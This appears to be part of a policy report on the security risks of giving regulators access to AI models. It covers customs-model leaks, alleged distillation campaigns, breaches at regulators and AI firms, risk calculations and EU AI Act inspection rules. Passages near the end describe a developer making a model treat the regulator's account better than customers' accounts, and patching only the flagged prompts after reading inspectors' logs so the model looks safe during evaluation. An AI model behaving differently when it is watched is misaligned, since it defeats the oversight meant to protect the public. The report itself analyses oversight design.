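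How much people can adapt depends on which features they can fake. The first three rows of this table use examples from the judgment, and the other rows use examples typical of fraud or customs models.

| Feature | What a cheat could do about it | Cost to the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit claimant has savings in an account that the tax office knows about but the municipality doesn't | Declare the account | The fraud ends |
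| A bank balance grows very fast | Keep the money elsewhere | Inconvenience, and a risk of losing it |
| Someone rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time | Use other people's names | Accomplices, who may talk |
| A home where a claimant is registered uses very little water | Run the taps | A slightly higher bill |
| A declared weight is unusual for the goods | Declare a different weight | Almost nothing, until someone weighs the container |
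| An importer has no trading history | Buy or corrupt an established firm | A lot of money, and witnesses |

Features that suspects report about themselves are the easiest to fake. Records made by others, such as a port's weighbridge reading, a scanner image or an employer's wage return, are harder to fake because a cheat must corrupt a person or tamper with a machine. For the feature in the first row, the easiest way to avoid suspicion is to obey the law, so disclosing it might even reduce fraud. An agency worried about leaks could rely more on records that suspects don't control. It would still need to check that those records are fair to use, because it may be wrong to punish people for a feature they can't fake, such as the district where they grew up.

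The cargo example from the start gives a rough idea of how far a leak could reduce drug finds. About 545 of 100,000 containers held drugs, and officers found 50 of them in the model's 1,000 picks and five in 1,000 random searches. If every smuggler then got a copy of the model and could fake every feature it uses, officers would find nothing in the model's picks, and the monthly total would fall from 55 to the five or six found by random search. If officers stopped using the model and made all 2,000 searches at random, they would find about 11. If half of the model's 50 finds depended on features that smugglers couldn't fake, the total after the leak would be about 30.

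That is a heavy loss, and it explains why customs services guard their models. It is also an upper estimate, since it assumes the leak reaches every smuggler at once. Importers already learn something without a leak, because they can see which of their shipments officers open. Customs would also notice a problem from its random searches, because the share of drug shipments would collapse among the model's picks but stay about the same or rise slightly among the random ones. It could then change the threshold that day and retrain the model on features that are harder to fake.

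Anyone who has a copy of a fixed model and its fixed threshold can predict its decisions, which in Shannon's terms makes it a cipher with only one key. Random selection is more like a cipher whose key customs changes every day, so officers could explain the method in full to a smuggler without making their searches predictable. But random searches alone find far fewer drugs than a good secret model, so customs needs both, and the model should stay confidential even when a regulator may see it.

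### What attackers can get without a regulator

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use, hid behind intermediaries to get round regional blocks and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their staff.

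The agencies believe that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. These are accusations by one side in a technological rivalry, and some of the details are inconsistent. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason to be careful with the particulars, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

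If the charge is broadly right, foreign competitors got much of what they wanted by sending queries, without a regulator's help. Billions of tokens over millions of requests is very roughly 1,000 tokens per request, about the length of an ordinary chatbot exchange, so a single request needn't look suspicious. Where a rival can already imitate a released model by buying its answers, the extra harm from stealing its weights is less than the model's full value. A developer that sells answers to millions of people also has a weak case for refusing a regulator the same kind of access.

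However, distillation produces only an imitation, which may lack abilities that the distiller never thought to ask about. It can't copy an unreleased model or a version without safety training, since neither is on sale, and it doesn't reveal a company's internal test results or training code. A regulator that holds any of these has something a foreign rival can't get by buying a subscription. The demand for distilled answers also suggests that rivals would value the original weights.

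Inspectors' own test records would be only a minor help to an attacker. They would have some value for distillation because they would include the model's written reasoning, which evaluators get even at the lowest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe. The agencies name extracting this reasoning as one of the more advanced distillation tactics. But a regulator that ran 100,000 tests with answers of 2,000 tokens each would hold 200 million tokens, at most a tenth of what the Chinese companies allegedly took. The records would be more valuable to someone looking for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a regulator should guard the few that contain such prompts more closely than the rest.

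Defences against distillation can also hinder regulators. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts with very heavy use, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An inspector who tests a model anonymously through an ordinary customer account may look like a distiller, and could unknowingly receive altered answers and misjudge the model. To avoid this, the developer has to know which account is the regulator's, but it could then make the model behave better for that account than for customers. Inspectors could check for this by comparing a sample of their answers with those ordinary users receive, or by looking for special treatment in the company's logs.

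## Whether regulators are easier to breach than companies

Regulators of finance, medicines and chemical plants have exposed secrets that companies gave them. AI companies have also lost secrets, to hackers and to their own staff. No theft of a frontier model from a regulator is publicly known, so estimates of *p*, the chance of theft that regulator access adds, have to rely on these other cases.

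### What regulators have lost

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, receives company filings through a system called EDGAR. In 2016 a hacker bypassed its login controls and took test files, which companies can send in advance to check that EDGAR will process the real filing. Some contained quarterly results that the companies had not yet announced. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders traded on these results before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. It charged a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and two companies. The SEC's chairman did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017, according to The Hill. Companies could have avoided part of the loss by sending test files without the real figures.

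In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, and took documents about Covid-19 vaccines. The EMA said the breach was limited to one IT application, but the documents belonged to other organisations. Mezher (2021), in *Cyberattack*, reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents from their submissions.

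Some of the files appeared online in January 2021. The EMA found that individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined messages from different users and added titles in a way that "could undermine trust in vaccines". The title of one post linking to the files began "Astonishing fraud!", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later reported, citing sources close to the investigation, that Russian and Chinese spies had each broken into the agency. If a state was behind the leak, it combined espionage with disinformation, which is common in hybrid warfare.

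A hostile intelligence service could do the same with an AI inspector's emails. It wouldn't need to steal the model, because it could publish a few candid messages about the model's errors in a misleading order. The regulator would then struggle to defend itself without publishing the confidential originals.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran a programme in which chemical plants reported which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a remote-access device, made by Ivanti, that served the programme's online tool. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed a hidden program on the device and used it several times over two days. The tool held plants' security plans, assessments of their weaknesses and personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism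 checks.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or taken any data. It had encrypted the files and stored the keys where an intruder with that kind of access could not reach them. But Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so for six months CISA had been holding files from a programme that no longer operated. Deleting the files would have been safer than encrypting them, though CISA may need them if Congress revives the programme.

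An intruder used an account with administrator rights to read staff mailboxes at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks. The OCC (2025) found that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in its examinations. The law firm WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* (2025) reports that the breach covered more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails between May 2024 and February 2025. The OCC's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Bloomberg reported that the large banks JPMorgan Chase and BNY then shared less information with the OCC electronically. A breach can therefore make later inspections worse as well as expose information from earlier ones.

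Regulators' staff can also leak secrets without hacking. In 2019 the SEC found that KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, had obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the PCAOB, the American audit watchdog, planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB staff, including some whom KPMG had hired. KPMG employees then revised papers from finished audits before the inspectors could see them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams. The AI equivalent would be an inspector who takes a job at a developer and shares the questions planned for the next round of tests.

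### Breaches in Brussels and the Netherlands in 2026

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which disclosed two breaches in the first three months of 2026. On 30 January the Commission found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The intruder may have seen some employees' names and mobile numbers. The Commission contained the attack within nine hours and found no sign that the devices themselves had been affected.

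The Dutch data protection authority, which has also coordinated the country's supervision of algorithms since 2023, had a similar breach at about the same time. Rutte and van Marum (2026), two Dutch ministers, told parliament that intruders had seen its employees' names, work email addresses and phone numbers. The intruders had exploited a flaw in Ivanti's software for managing mobile devices. The Commission did not name the product involved in its breach, but The Stack points out that the Commission discovered the attack a day after Ivanti warned of critical flaws in that software.

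Staff lists are far less valuable than the files those staff inspect, but they could still help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to befriend, bribe or target with a convincing fake email.

The Commission's second breach was larger. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, it began when the Commission's normal updates installed a version of Trivy, a tool that searches software for security flaws, that attackers had tampered with. On 19 March the attackers obtained a secret key to a cloud account that ran public websites. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had enough access to take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, relating to websites of up to 71 clients within the EU institutions. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a gang that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, put the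 files online.

CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the key might have allowed it. The Commission said that its internal systems were unaffected. Nothing in CERT-EU's account suggests that the attackers reached AI inspection files. The Commission had not explained how it would secure Mythos. The breach gives anyone deciding whether to send model weights to the Commission a reason to ask how separate the inspectors' systems are from its other systems.

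It is too early to judge the AI Office on its own record. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit using these powers had 36 people when they took effect in August 2026. Four months without a publicly known theft would be weak evidence of good security, even if the unit had collected many models.

### What AI companies have lost

The clearest case of AI espionage inside a company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.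 Meanwhile he was founding an AI company in China, and he also applied to a government talent programme there.

The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, and that this helped him escape immediate detection. A dishonest inspector who is allowed to read documents on a networked laptop could use the same method. Ding took designs rather than a model, so limits on copying large weight files would not have stopped him.

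On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The following week, FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of placing it, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. OpenAI said it had evidence that the engineer planned to place more devices, but no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

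Foreign governments may also want an insider to get them the personal data a company holds. American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees over a scheme to pass information about users to Saudi officials (Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). An inspector who reads a chatbot's logs or a border system's training data would have access to similar information.

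Outsiders have got into AI companies too. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those reached. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents entered through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

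Hackers also claimed in May 2026 to have stolen source code from Mistral, a French AI developer, and threatened to leak it. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) presents the theft as fact, but the only confirmation it reports from Mistral is that a software kit the company supplies to developers was contaminated.

None of these cases involved the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, but Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks a hostile country could steal them. He told The Guardian that AI companies "do not have security that would prevent" such a theft (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Irving's opinion carries some weight because of his former job, and it fits reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below RAND's security level 3. However, he was not comparing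 companies with regulators, and a regulator might be no better at stopping a determined state.

### Why the two lists do not give breach rates

Calculating a breach rate requires the number of organisations that could have been breached and the number of years they were observed. Five breaches among 500 regulators over ten years would be a rate of 0.1% a year, while five among ten AI companies over two years would be 25% a year. The cases above can't be used to calculate such rates because they don't come from a defined pool of organisations. They were chosen because they are well documented and involve secrets worth stealing.

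Public bodies also have stricter duties than companies to report security incidents, so a count of public reports would make companies look safer than they are. EU institutions must tell CERT-EU about a significant incident within 24 hours, and American agencies must notify Congress of major ones, as the OCC did in April 2025. Companies often don't have to report an incident if no personal data is involved. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of how its technology worked. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and had not stolen information about customers or partners.

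Skilled spies can leave no trace, so the worst thefts may be missing from either list. Better monitoring can also make an organisation's record look worse, because it detects intrusions that a careless organisation would never notice. A small regulator may have had no breaches only because it held nothing attackers wanted.

The SEC's cases allow a fairer comparison because the secrets were similar. Before he targeted the SEC, the hacker in the EDGAR case had helped steal unpublished company announcements from newswires, the private firms that distribute them. The SEC (2015) alleged that hackers and traders made more than $100 million from that scheme. Other traders made almost $3 million from secrets hacked from two New York law firms, according to the SEC's *Chinese Traders Charged With Trading on Hacked Nonpublic Information* (2016). Profits don't measure security, since they depend on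 how long a scheme lasts and how well people trade. But these cases do suggest that secrets are already at risk before they reach a government office.

The cases are more useful for showing where organisations lose material. The OCC lost examination data from email, the Commission lost website data through a security tool, and intruders got into Anthropic through another company's software. An inspection team could store model weights securely and still lose its most damaging findings through email. The team should assess the security of every place where inspectors write, send or store their work.

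### When the inspector works for a hostile state

The risks discussed so far involve an honest regulator losing material to someone else. A government can also use an inspection to gather intelligence itself, and better security at the regulator's office doesn't prevent that.

Reuters reported in June 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian reviewers examine the source code of their products. Russia required the reviews before it would approve some security products for sale, saying it wanted to check that foreign spies had not hidden backdoors in them. The FSB, Russia's security service, was one of the agencies involved. Reuters counted reviews of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the following three years.

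Russia had a legitimate reason to look for backdoors, as does any government that buys foreign security software. But the same search can reveal accidental flaws that the reviewing state could use against the software's other customers. Companies tried to limit this risk with "clean rooms", where reviewers could read code but not copy or alter it. Symantec, an American security company, still stopped taking part because it doubted that the laboratory doing the review was independent of the Russian state.

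In October 2017 Reuters reported a more worrying case, in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a Russian company, Echelon, to review ArcSight, software the Pentagon used to detect intrusions into its networks. The review took place at a Hewlett Packard Enterprise site outside Russia, and the company said that no code left the premises. Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Reuters found no one who knew of a hack resulting from the review.

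The absence of a known hack is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who learned of a flaw this way would have no reason to reveal the source. The ArcSight review also shows the limit of on-site inspection, which can stop an inspector from leaving with a two-terabyte file but not from remembering a serious flaw that may take only a sentence to describe. In 2018 Congress responded by requiring companies that sell software to the American military to disclose whether they have let certain foreign governments review it. Companies can still accept inspections abroad, and the military, as the most exposed customer, can decide what to buy.

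BSA's fear of setting a precedent is better founded for code than for weights, because a company that already gives the EU access to its code will find it harder to tell another government that it never allows such access. The company could still refuse on the ground that the other government's inspectors answer to an intelligence service.

### Compulsory reports of software flaws

A state can also learn about security flaws without inspecting anything, by making companies report them. Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a flaw in its product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

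*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some that work with China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and China's hackers may also have become better at finding flaws. But the rule makes misuse easy, because the state can learn about a flaw before most companies could fix it.

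The EU has its own reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital parts. From 11 September 2026, the Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any that the company learns of in its product | Those with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them |
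| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for more detail |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Who may see it next | Other state bodies, including some linked to intelligence | Response teams in other affected member states |

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts asked EU lawmakers in an open letter to change this duty. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of unfixed flaws, which would attract hackers and could tempt governments to use the flaws for spying. They said rushed reports could also interfere with fixing the flaws. They wanted an explicit ban on using reports for intelligence or surveillance, and proposed that companies report a flaw within 72 hours of a fix becoming available.

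Lawmakers kept the early deadline but added some safeguards. The team that first receives a report can delay passing it to other countries for as long as is strictly necessary for cybersecurity reasons. In exceptional cases, even ENISA initially learns only that a report exists, along with general information about the product and the type of attack. The definition of an exploited flaw excludes tests by honest researchers. The final law did not include the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted.

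The EU's reporting duty covers only flaws that somebody has already exploited, whereas a Chinese report may give the state a flaw that no attacker has found. A leak from the EU's database would therefore mainly spread known attacks to more attackers, which could still do great harm if the fix were weeks away. It is too early to judge the safeguards from experience.

An AI regulator could apply the EU's delay to its own lists of model faults. The first office to receive a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could tell its counterparts that the fault exists and how serious it is, but withhold the prompt until the developer has dealt with the fault. The other offices could then press the developer for a repair, but couldn't test it themselves.

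### How risks add up across many copies

How much these dangers raise *p* depends heavily on how many bodies hold the material. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing a model's weights in any year. A regulator with a 2% chance of losing its copy raises the total to about 7%, if the two risks are independent:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069.

Now suppose 27 national authorities each hold a copy, again at 2%. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

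1 − 0.95 × 0.98²⁷ = 0.45.

In this example, which uses invented percentages, each authority is safer than the company, but together they raise the risk of a breach from 5% to 45%. The EU doesn't plan to give every frontier model to 27 authorities, because the AI Office supervises those models. The calculation matters more for systems that national authorities inspect, and for developers that face similar demands from many countries.

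In practice, breaches are often not independent. After the Ivanti flaw of January 2026, the Dutch government (2026) found traces of misuse, or could not rule it out, at the data protection authority, the medicines regulator, the council for the judiciary, the prison service and several other bodies. Suppose the 27 authorities still have a 2% risk each, but 1.5 percentage points of that risk come from software they all use. The chance of losing at least one copy then falls from 45% to about 18%, because many of the breaches would happen in the same year.

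That lower figure is reassuring only if the copies are identical, so that the first theft does nearly all the harm. If each authority holds its own country's customs model, there is a 1.5% chance each year that an attacker uses the shared flaw to steal all 27 at once. A hostile state could then help smugglers at ports across the EU in the same week. If the shared software adds 1.5 points to each authority's 2%, instead of accounting for part of it, the chance of at least one theft rises slightly, to 46%.

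The company and the regulator can also share a weakness. If half of the regulator's 2% risk falls in years when the same attacker also steals from the company, the total risk is 6% instead of 7%.

Authorities could cut the risk by sharing one central copy of the weights. A central store would attract more attackers, but even if it had a 10% chance of theft, the chance of the weights being stolen from either the store or the company would be only 14.5%. Alternatively, all 27 authorities could keep test reports but no weights. The chance of losing the weights would then stay at the company's 5%, though there would still be about a 42% chance that at least one authority lost its reports.

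| Who holds the weights | Yearly chance that at least one copy gets out |
|---|---|
| The company alone | 5% |
| The company and one regulator | 7% |
| The company and 27 independent authorities | 45% |
| The company and 27 authorities with mostly shared risks | 18% |
| The company and one central store with a 10% risk | 14.5% |
| The company, while 27 authorities hold only test reports | 5% |

If theft of the weights counts as 100 units of harm and a leak of test reports alone counts as 2, the expected yearly harm is about 45 with 27 full copies. With 27 sets of reports it is about 5.8, including 5 from the company's own risk. In this example, the authorities' files would leak often but add less than 1 to the expected harm.

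A regulator could also split stored weights between two offices, so that a thief needs both halves. If each office has an independent 2% risk of losing its half in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. If the offices share software, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 1.5%, nearly 40 times as high, so they should avoid the same suppliers. Inspectors can't run a model from half of its weights, so splitting would suit weights kept as evidence for a later dispute better than weights in regular use.

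These figures also assume that each regulator keeps its copy all year. If the single regulator with the 2% yearly risk kept the weights for one month and then deleted every copy, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to the company's 5%, instead of 1.9.

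## Whether legal conditions on access protect the material

EU law already requires authorities to delete inspection material they no longer need. Such rules can lower *p*, the chance of theft that regulator access adds, because an attacker can't steal a file that no longer exists. Other rules only set penalties for leaks. They may restrain an inspector with a career to lose, but a foreign spy will ignore them.

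### What national authorities can see

The EU AI Act has separate inspection rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities inspect most high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or that police use to profile suspects. *Article 74* gives these authorities "full access" to a system's documentation and to the data its maker used to train and test it, as far as their tasks require. Where appropriate, they can read this material remotely, subject to security safeguards.

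An authority that requests source code must give reasons and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the authority must have exhausted the checks it can do with the maker's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

These conditions keep most code with the maker, but they can hinder an inspector when the maker has hidden a fault. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory test, so an inspector with only those results would have struggled to show that testing was insufficient. Once somebody had measured the same cars on the road, the gap between the two results would have been a strong reason to ask for the engine software. Under the AI Act, an inspector who suspects concealment should therefore try to test the system in real use before asking for its code.

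Under *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, protect them with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it.

The limits on collection and storage could greatly reduce the amount of material an intruder could steal. Suppose an authority opens 24 cases a year, takes source code in every case and keeps it for two years. An intruder could find code from 48 cases on its servers. If the authority deleted the code after two months, the intruder would find code from about four cases. If it also asked for code in only a quarter of its cases, the intruder would usually find code from one.

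The cybersecurity duty is less definite, because Article 78 doesn't specify which attackers an authority should prepare for. Measures that are adequate against a criminal gang may fail against a state's best hackers. The article also doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that an authority has deleted its files.

Article 78 also lets the Commission and national governments exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. An agreement can bind the foreign regulator's staff, but hackers then have another place to steal the information from.

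### Systems that police forces build themselves

Article 78(3) has a stricter rule for high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities developed or commissioned and use under their own name. The technical documentation must stay on the authority's premises. Inspectors can demand to see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only those with the right security clearance may read either.

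The right to a copy weakens the premises rule, because a cleared inspector could take the documentation back to an office with worse security than the police station it came from. The clearance rule still applies there, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the office's network from reading the copy.

The rule also depends on who supplied the system. If a police force builds its own face-matching system, the documentation stays with the police. If it instead buys a similar product that a company sells under its own name, the company is the provider, and neither the premises rule nor the clearance rule in Article 78(3) applies. But the documentation for both systems could be equally useful to a criminal who wants to avoid recognition.

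The premises rule covers only technical documentation, which usually helps an attacker less than training data or source code. The data and code are still subject to the general duties of necessity, security and deletion. The Act doesn't explicitly require inspectors to read them on site, but an authority could insist on it, and Article 74's reference to security safeguards supports that.

The EU AI Act requires each country to choose its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions, to inspect police and border systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor inspects systems used by EU bodies. These offices have experience with sensitive records, but they are still vulnerable to attack, as the breach at the Dutch data protection authority in early 2026 shows.

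The cargo model described at the start may fall outside most of these rules. The Act's preamble says that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. If a model scores only containers and belongs to no other high-risk category, inspectors would have to rely on more general market surveillance powers or on national law.

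### Later deadlines and new powers for the AI Office

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, and Articles 74 and 92 since 2 August 2026, but many of the requirements inspectors would check don't apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

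High-risk systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until the requirements apply, an authority will struggle to use Article 74(13), because it would have to show that it needs source code to check compliance with rules that aren't yet binding. The delay therefore postpones some of the risk of theft and some of the benefit of inspection.

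The Omnibus also added Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems. The Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose maker also built the general-purpose model they run on, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities still supervise systems that police or border authorities provide.

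Under Article 75a, AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, question employees, examine data and take copies. They can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. They can also order it to keep data and documents that might be needed as evidence. This last power could improve security, because the office has less reason to store a file itself if it can make the company preserve it.

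The on-site powers allow secure inspection but don't require it. Officials may read a sensitive document at the company's office and leave it there, or they may take it to Brussels. The powers also cover only premises in the EU, so if a developer keeps its weights in an American data centre, officials who enter its Dublin office may not find the model there.

Article 75a also increases the number of people who hold information. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance, and must share their findings with the relevant national authorities. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents they need for their work from market surveillance authorities. Both rules serve good purposes; a body that investigates discrimination, for example, needs evidence. But they also mean that more offices have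 to protect the material, and the AI Office can't secure other authorities' email systems.

The remaining new articles deal with commitments, fines and companies' rights. Article 75d entitles an accused company to see the AI Office's file, under terms the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, the AI Office sets the terms.

### Access to general-purpose models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the whole EU. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, but doesn't have to.

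Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to exhaust other tests before it asks for source code. As the Act is worded, the code of a frontier model could therefore be easier to demand than the code of a recruitment tool. A supporter of deep access could defend this difference because a frontier model could do more harm. But the material is also worth more to a thief, so the lighter conditions apply where both the possible harm and the incentive to steal are greatest.

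Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include source code, weights, the infrastructure hosting the model and everything the developer's employees can reach. Inspectors may also be allowed to change the system's state while they interact with it.

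Industry groups had asked for a narrower text. BSA wanted the Commission to drop employee-level access and replace "modify" with "inspect", because inspectors might alter a model that customers are using. It also pointed out that many developers rent their servers, so they may have no legal right to let an inspector in. It proposed limiting the power to infrastructure the developer owns or controls, with a separate procedure for cloud companies.

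The Commission kept all these forms of access, but not every inspection may use them, because each decision must specify the means and conditions of access, and the AI Act still limits access to what is strictly necessary. For example, the Commission could allow inspectors to modify only a test copy kept separate from the version that serves customers. Inspectors could then experiment, but someone who stole an inspector's login couldn't use it to sabotage the live service.

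The regulation doesn't mention versions of a model without safety training. Uuk had asked for explicit access to them as well as to the finished product, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The regulation's list of access types is open-ended, so the Commission could probably still request such a version. That version would need tighter conditions than the public one, since a thief would not have to remove the safeguards.

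Article 3 covers the outside experts who may evaluate models for the Commission. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether that person has or can use proper security procedures. CCIA Europe had wanted such procedures to be compulsory and verified before appointment. The final wording requires an assessment, but doesn't expressly forbid the Commission from appointing an expert who does badly. Once appointed, experts must maintain appropriate security, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. The duties in Article 78(2), including deletion, also apply to the experts.

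The regulation doesn't stop experts from working on competing developers' models, though the Commission has to consider their earlier evaluations and business ties when it judges their independence. Developers can raise concerns about an expert, but only about whether the expert meets the AI Act's criteria.

### Who can read the Commission's file

If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence. Under Article 8, the developer's staff receive the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' own internal and confidential papers.

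Suppose a small firm complains about the large developer whose model it uses and submits its product plans as evidence. A rival developer supplies unpublished test results for comparison. The accused developer's outside advisers could then read both. They are not allowed to pass the contents to their client, and they must tell the Commission if they join the accused developer or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation ends.

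A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, needs to be able to challenge the evidence. But law firms are also targets, as the thefts from two New York firms showed. The Commission can reduce this risk by making advisers read sensitive documents at its offices, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document altogether. CCIA Europe wanted access limited to people with a need to know. The Commission could apply that idea to individual files, for example by showing code to a technical expert but not to an economist who has no reason to read it.

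The Commission may also keep files on a possible fine for a long time. It has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If it kept a model's weights as evidence for ten years, with a 2% chance of theft each year, the chance that they would be stolen would be about 18%. The duty to delete material "as soon as it is no longer needed" would not require deletion while the weights were still needed as evidence. Inspectors could avoid the problem by recording their tests and results and leaving a sealed copy of the weights with the developer or a trusted third party.

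The rules on sending documents also put convenience ahead of keeping material off networks. Companies must send documents digitally unless that is impossible or exceedingly difficult. A developer has no general right to deliver a list of unfixed faults on paper, although it could ask the Commission to read the list at the developer's premises. For live data, such as an API feed, the Commission chooses how the data is sent and may invite the developer to propose another method.

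### The dispute over logs

Developers normally record who uses their systems and what those users do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the March draft of the regulation would have let the Commission make a developer "disable and remove any logging measures" that could record the Commission's access, as far as this was necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. The final text keeps this power and its limit but drops "and remove".

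The draft could be read as allowing the Commission to make a developer uninstall its logging software or erase existing records. The final wording covers only switching logs off, so a developer can turn them on again after the evaluation. This change gives little protection against misuse during the evaluation, because the Commission can still ask the developer not to keep the records that would reveal it.

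Uuk calls the power "welcome and proportionate", because a developer that watched the Commission's tests could change how its model behaves. If inspectors sent 400 prompts about nerve agents on Monday and the model gave dangerous answers to 20, a developer that read the logs could block those 20 overnight. On Tuesday the model would refuse them, even though slightly different prompts would still get dangerous answers. A less honest developer could also learn from the logs what the inspectors plan to study next.

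BSA objects that Article 92 gives no basis for the power and that, without logs, a developer can't verify that inspectors used code, weights or servers only for the stated purpose. It proposes a logging protocol that both sides agree on, which would protect the confidentiality of the tests and the developer's security.

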